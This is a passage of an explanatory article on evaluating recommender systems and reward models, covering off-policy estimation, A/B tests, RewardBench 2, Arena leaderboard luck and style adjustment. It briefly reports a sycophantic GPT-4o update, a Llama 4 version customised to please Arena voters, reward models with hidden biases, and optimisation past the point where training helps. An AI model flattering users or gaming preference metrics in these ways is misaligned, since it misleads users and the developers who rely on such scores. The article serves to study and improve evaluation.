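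When the dense test scored each recommender's top ten films, the highest $\tau$ for any ordinary test was only 0.29, meaning the two tests agreed on which of two recommenders was better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the top 100 films, the highest $\tau$ was 0.43, or about 72 percent agreement. Two versions of matrix factorisation that did very well on the dense data ranked no higher than 22nd on any ordinary test. The disagreement may partly reflect the difference between wanting to see a film and liking it afterwards, and 51 people are a small sample. Even so, a small gain on held-out ratings is weak evidence that a recommender is better.

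### Estimating results from logged probabilities

If a recommender chooses partly at random and records its probabilities, a developer can estimate how a different one would have done without showing it to anyone. This is called off-policy evaluation. It applies IPS to the system's choices instead of the users':

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_n)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_n)}\,Y_n$$

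Here $y_n$ is the item the old system showed, the fraction is the new system's chance of showing it divided by the old system's, and $Y_n$ is 1 if the user liked it. In the earlier example, 50 percent of listeners like song A and 60 percent like song B. The old system plays A 90 percent of the time, and the new one would play B 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 plays, the log should contain 450 likes for A, each with a weight of 1/9, and 60 likes for B, each with a weight of 9. The estimate is $(50 + 540)/1000$, or 59 percent, which is the true share of the new system's plays that listeners would like.

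But the estimate is noisy because it depends mostly on the 100 plays of B. It is only about as precise as an estimate made by playing 54 listeners songs that the new system chose.

### Testing on live users

Interleaving compares two rankings by merging them into one list. The system takes the best remaining item from each ranking in turn, tossing a coin in each round to decide which ranking goes first, and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the item. Since every user sees both rankings, a person who clicks on everything helps both equally. Interleaving therefore usually needs far fewer users than an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one system or the other. But it measures only which ranking's items attract more clicks, so it would favour clickbait.

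A/B tests can measure anything the company records, including how long people stay. They are less reliable for picking a winner than they may seem. Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, shows that they can choose the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, even though they estimate each algorithm's performance more accurately. The reason lies in the variance of the difference between two estimates:

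$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A - \hat V_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A, \hat V_B)$$

An A/B test uses different people for each algorithm, so the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, their difference has a standard error of 1.41. An offline evaluation uses the same log for both algorithms, so an unusually generous set of users raises both estimates. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of only 0.89. Comparing algorithms on the same log removes the noise they share, but it doesn't remove a bias that favours one of them.

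A long holdout keeps a small random group of users on one version for months or years while everyone else gets the other, as in Facebook's two-year test of its quality measures. Surveys of randomly chosen users are useful alongside any live test because the test can repeat the bias in the training data. This happened when OpenAI judged GPT-4o's sycophantic update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

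### Do offline gains carry over?

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes live testing as largely out of reach for academics, so published evidence from live tests comes mainly from companies. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran an experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. A single model served several groups of customers at once, with settings that gave each group a different mix of offline scores. This let them identify which scores moved with clicks, with purchases after a click and with units sold. Other shops can copy the method, but they can't assume the same scores will predict their own results.

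Offline results can agree closely with online results and still mislead. At Meta, the reward model's predictions of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. The model also predicted the hearts people gave while saying goodbye, which don't necessarily show that a response was good.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Held-out accuracy measures only how well a reward model predicts the choices people recorded. We also need to know whether people would make the same choices if they knew more, and whether the predictions still hold for the answers that a language model learns to write when trained on the reward model's scores.

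*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids recorded choices. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them written by real chatbot users and not previously released. For most prompts, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Programs checked some answers, for example to confirm that a text avoids a forbidden letter, and people checked the maths. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the model scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

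This makes the benchmark better evidence of informed judgement than a set of quick votes, at least on facts and maths. It provides little evidence about whether advice was wise or a joke was funny. Selection also affects the factual questions. The researchers used an answer only if two language models gave the same verdict on it, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

To test whether the scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, mostly in maths, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and every reward model with a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5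 raised that average to around 60, provided it suited the language model. So the benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones.

Results were much worse when a reward model came from a different starting model than the language model it was training, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the benchmark's top scorers hardly improved the language model at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy how a good reward model was trained instead of using the model itself. They also reported the best point in each training run, so a reward model that improved the language model at first and then made it worse would still score well. The experiment therefore can't show how far a developer can safely optimise.

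*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF (2024)* found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse language models. This may be because developers had begun choosing models by their RewardBench scores. Malik and colleagues found some sign of this. Scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

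A reward model can also score highly on a benchmark despite known biases. Skywork-Llama-8B leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1 percent, even though it has a position bias on maths questions. When Fein and colleagues reduced several reward models' biases related to length, uncertainty and position, the models' scores on the benchmark didn't fall significantly. If large changes in these biases barely affect the score, a developer can't use the score to detect them.

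Using another language model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with direct measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following, and that the judges favored style over factual accuracy.

### Picking the luckiest model on Arena

Arena tests finished models, so its votes can show whether people like what a model writes after training, which a benchmark of prepared answers can't. But the votes are immediate reactions, and developers can influence which results the public sees.

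*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Some companies had tested many versions in private and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky versions as well as good ones. With 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points too high on average, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 53 percent. With 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 13 points.

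The effect was much larger in Singh and colleagues' simulation, although they report it inconsistently, as 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the size depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the estimate from chance alone. Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is evidence of noise in the scores rather than of an unfair advantage.

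New votes remove the luck from a model's score because the company didn't use them to choose that version. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) still allows any company to test several versions.

But new votes can't correct for a model that a company has tuned to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it tested was customised for human preference. Companies can also train on Arena's data, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on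 the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit elsewhere. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human votes.

### Adjusting for style

Arena's correction for style adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as described earlier for length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running Arena, measures each feature as a proportional difference:

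$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

By this measure, 40 words against 20 is a big difference, while 520 against 500 is almost none. Length had eight times the effect of any kind of formatting. The adjusted ranking depended heavily on which features LMSYS included:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
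|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Anything left off the list still counts as quality. Arena later found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as format moved Grok-3 and the customised Llama 4 down the leaderboard. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. These adjustments make it harder to win by style alone, but a confident false answer of average length and tone would still benefit from its confidence.

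### Recommender methods on Arena

Arena has adopted several methods familiar from recommender research. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, a form of IPS that corrects for uneven exposure. In March 2026 it began turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These comparisons reach people who hadn't come to vote and who ask longer, harder questions. The new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to correct for each bias. It still drops comparisons where users skip the vote.

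Arena's ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses behaviour such as retries and file downloads as well as votes. Its steerability score had a selection problem because it measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The first scores 80 percent and the second 50 percent, although the second makes fewer mistakes and leaves fewer unfixed. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge.

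### A test for a new reward model

A developer deciding whether to replace a reward model could combine these methods. The sample sizes below give an 80 percent chance of detecting the stated difference at the 5 percent significance level. The costs are based on $40 per judgement, for an expert who earns $80 an hour and takes half an hour to check and compare two answers.

| Step | Difference it can detect | Sample | Cost |
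|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward models on random pairs | 3 points of accuracy | 2,000 pairs, of which experts judge 400 | $16,000 |
| Compare the language models they train | A 55–45 preference | 4 sets of 800 comparisons | $128,000, plus training |
| Ask users a week later | A fall in satisfaction from 80 to 78 percent | 6,500 replies from each group | 26,000 requests if half reply |
| Keep a long holdout | Half a point of retention, if about 50 percent of users stay | 100,000 users for six months | Running the old model |

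For the first step, the developer draws prompts at random from real use and answers at random from several models and styles, including unfashionable ones. Both reward models score every pair. If they agree on the winner in 80 percent of 2,000 pairs, those pairs can't show which model is more accurate, so experts need to judge only the other 400. The experts see the answers in random order and have time to look things up. If both reward models are right about 70 percent of the time, testing each on a separate sample would take about 7,000 judgements and cost $280,000.

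The developer then trains one language model against each reward model and stops both runs at the same two distances from the starting model, one short and one long. At each distance, experts compare the language model trained against the new reward model with the other trained model and with the starting model. Without the second comparison, they could miss a decline in both trained models. If the language model trained against the new reward model wins at the short distance and loses at the long one, the developer can still use that reward model but has to stop training earlier.

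For the live trial, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new language model and asks some of them a week later whether the answer helped. Detecting rare harm takes a larger trial. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of a mental health crisis, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users in each group, even if reviewers found every case. The developer should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release, including doubts from expert testers like those OpenAI overrode when it released its GPT-4o update.
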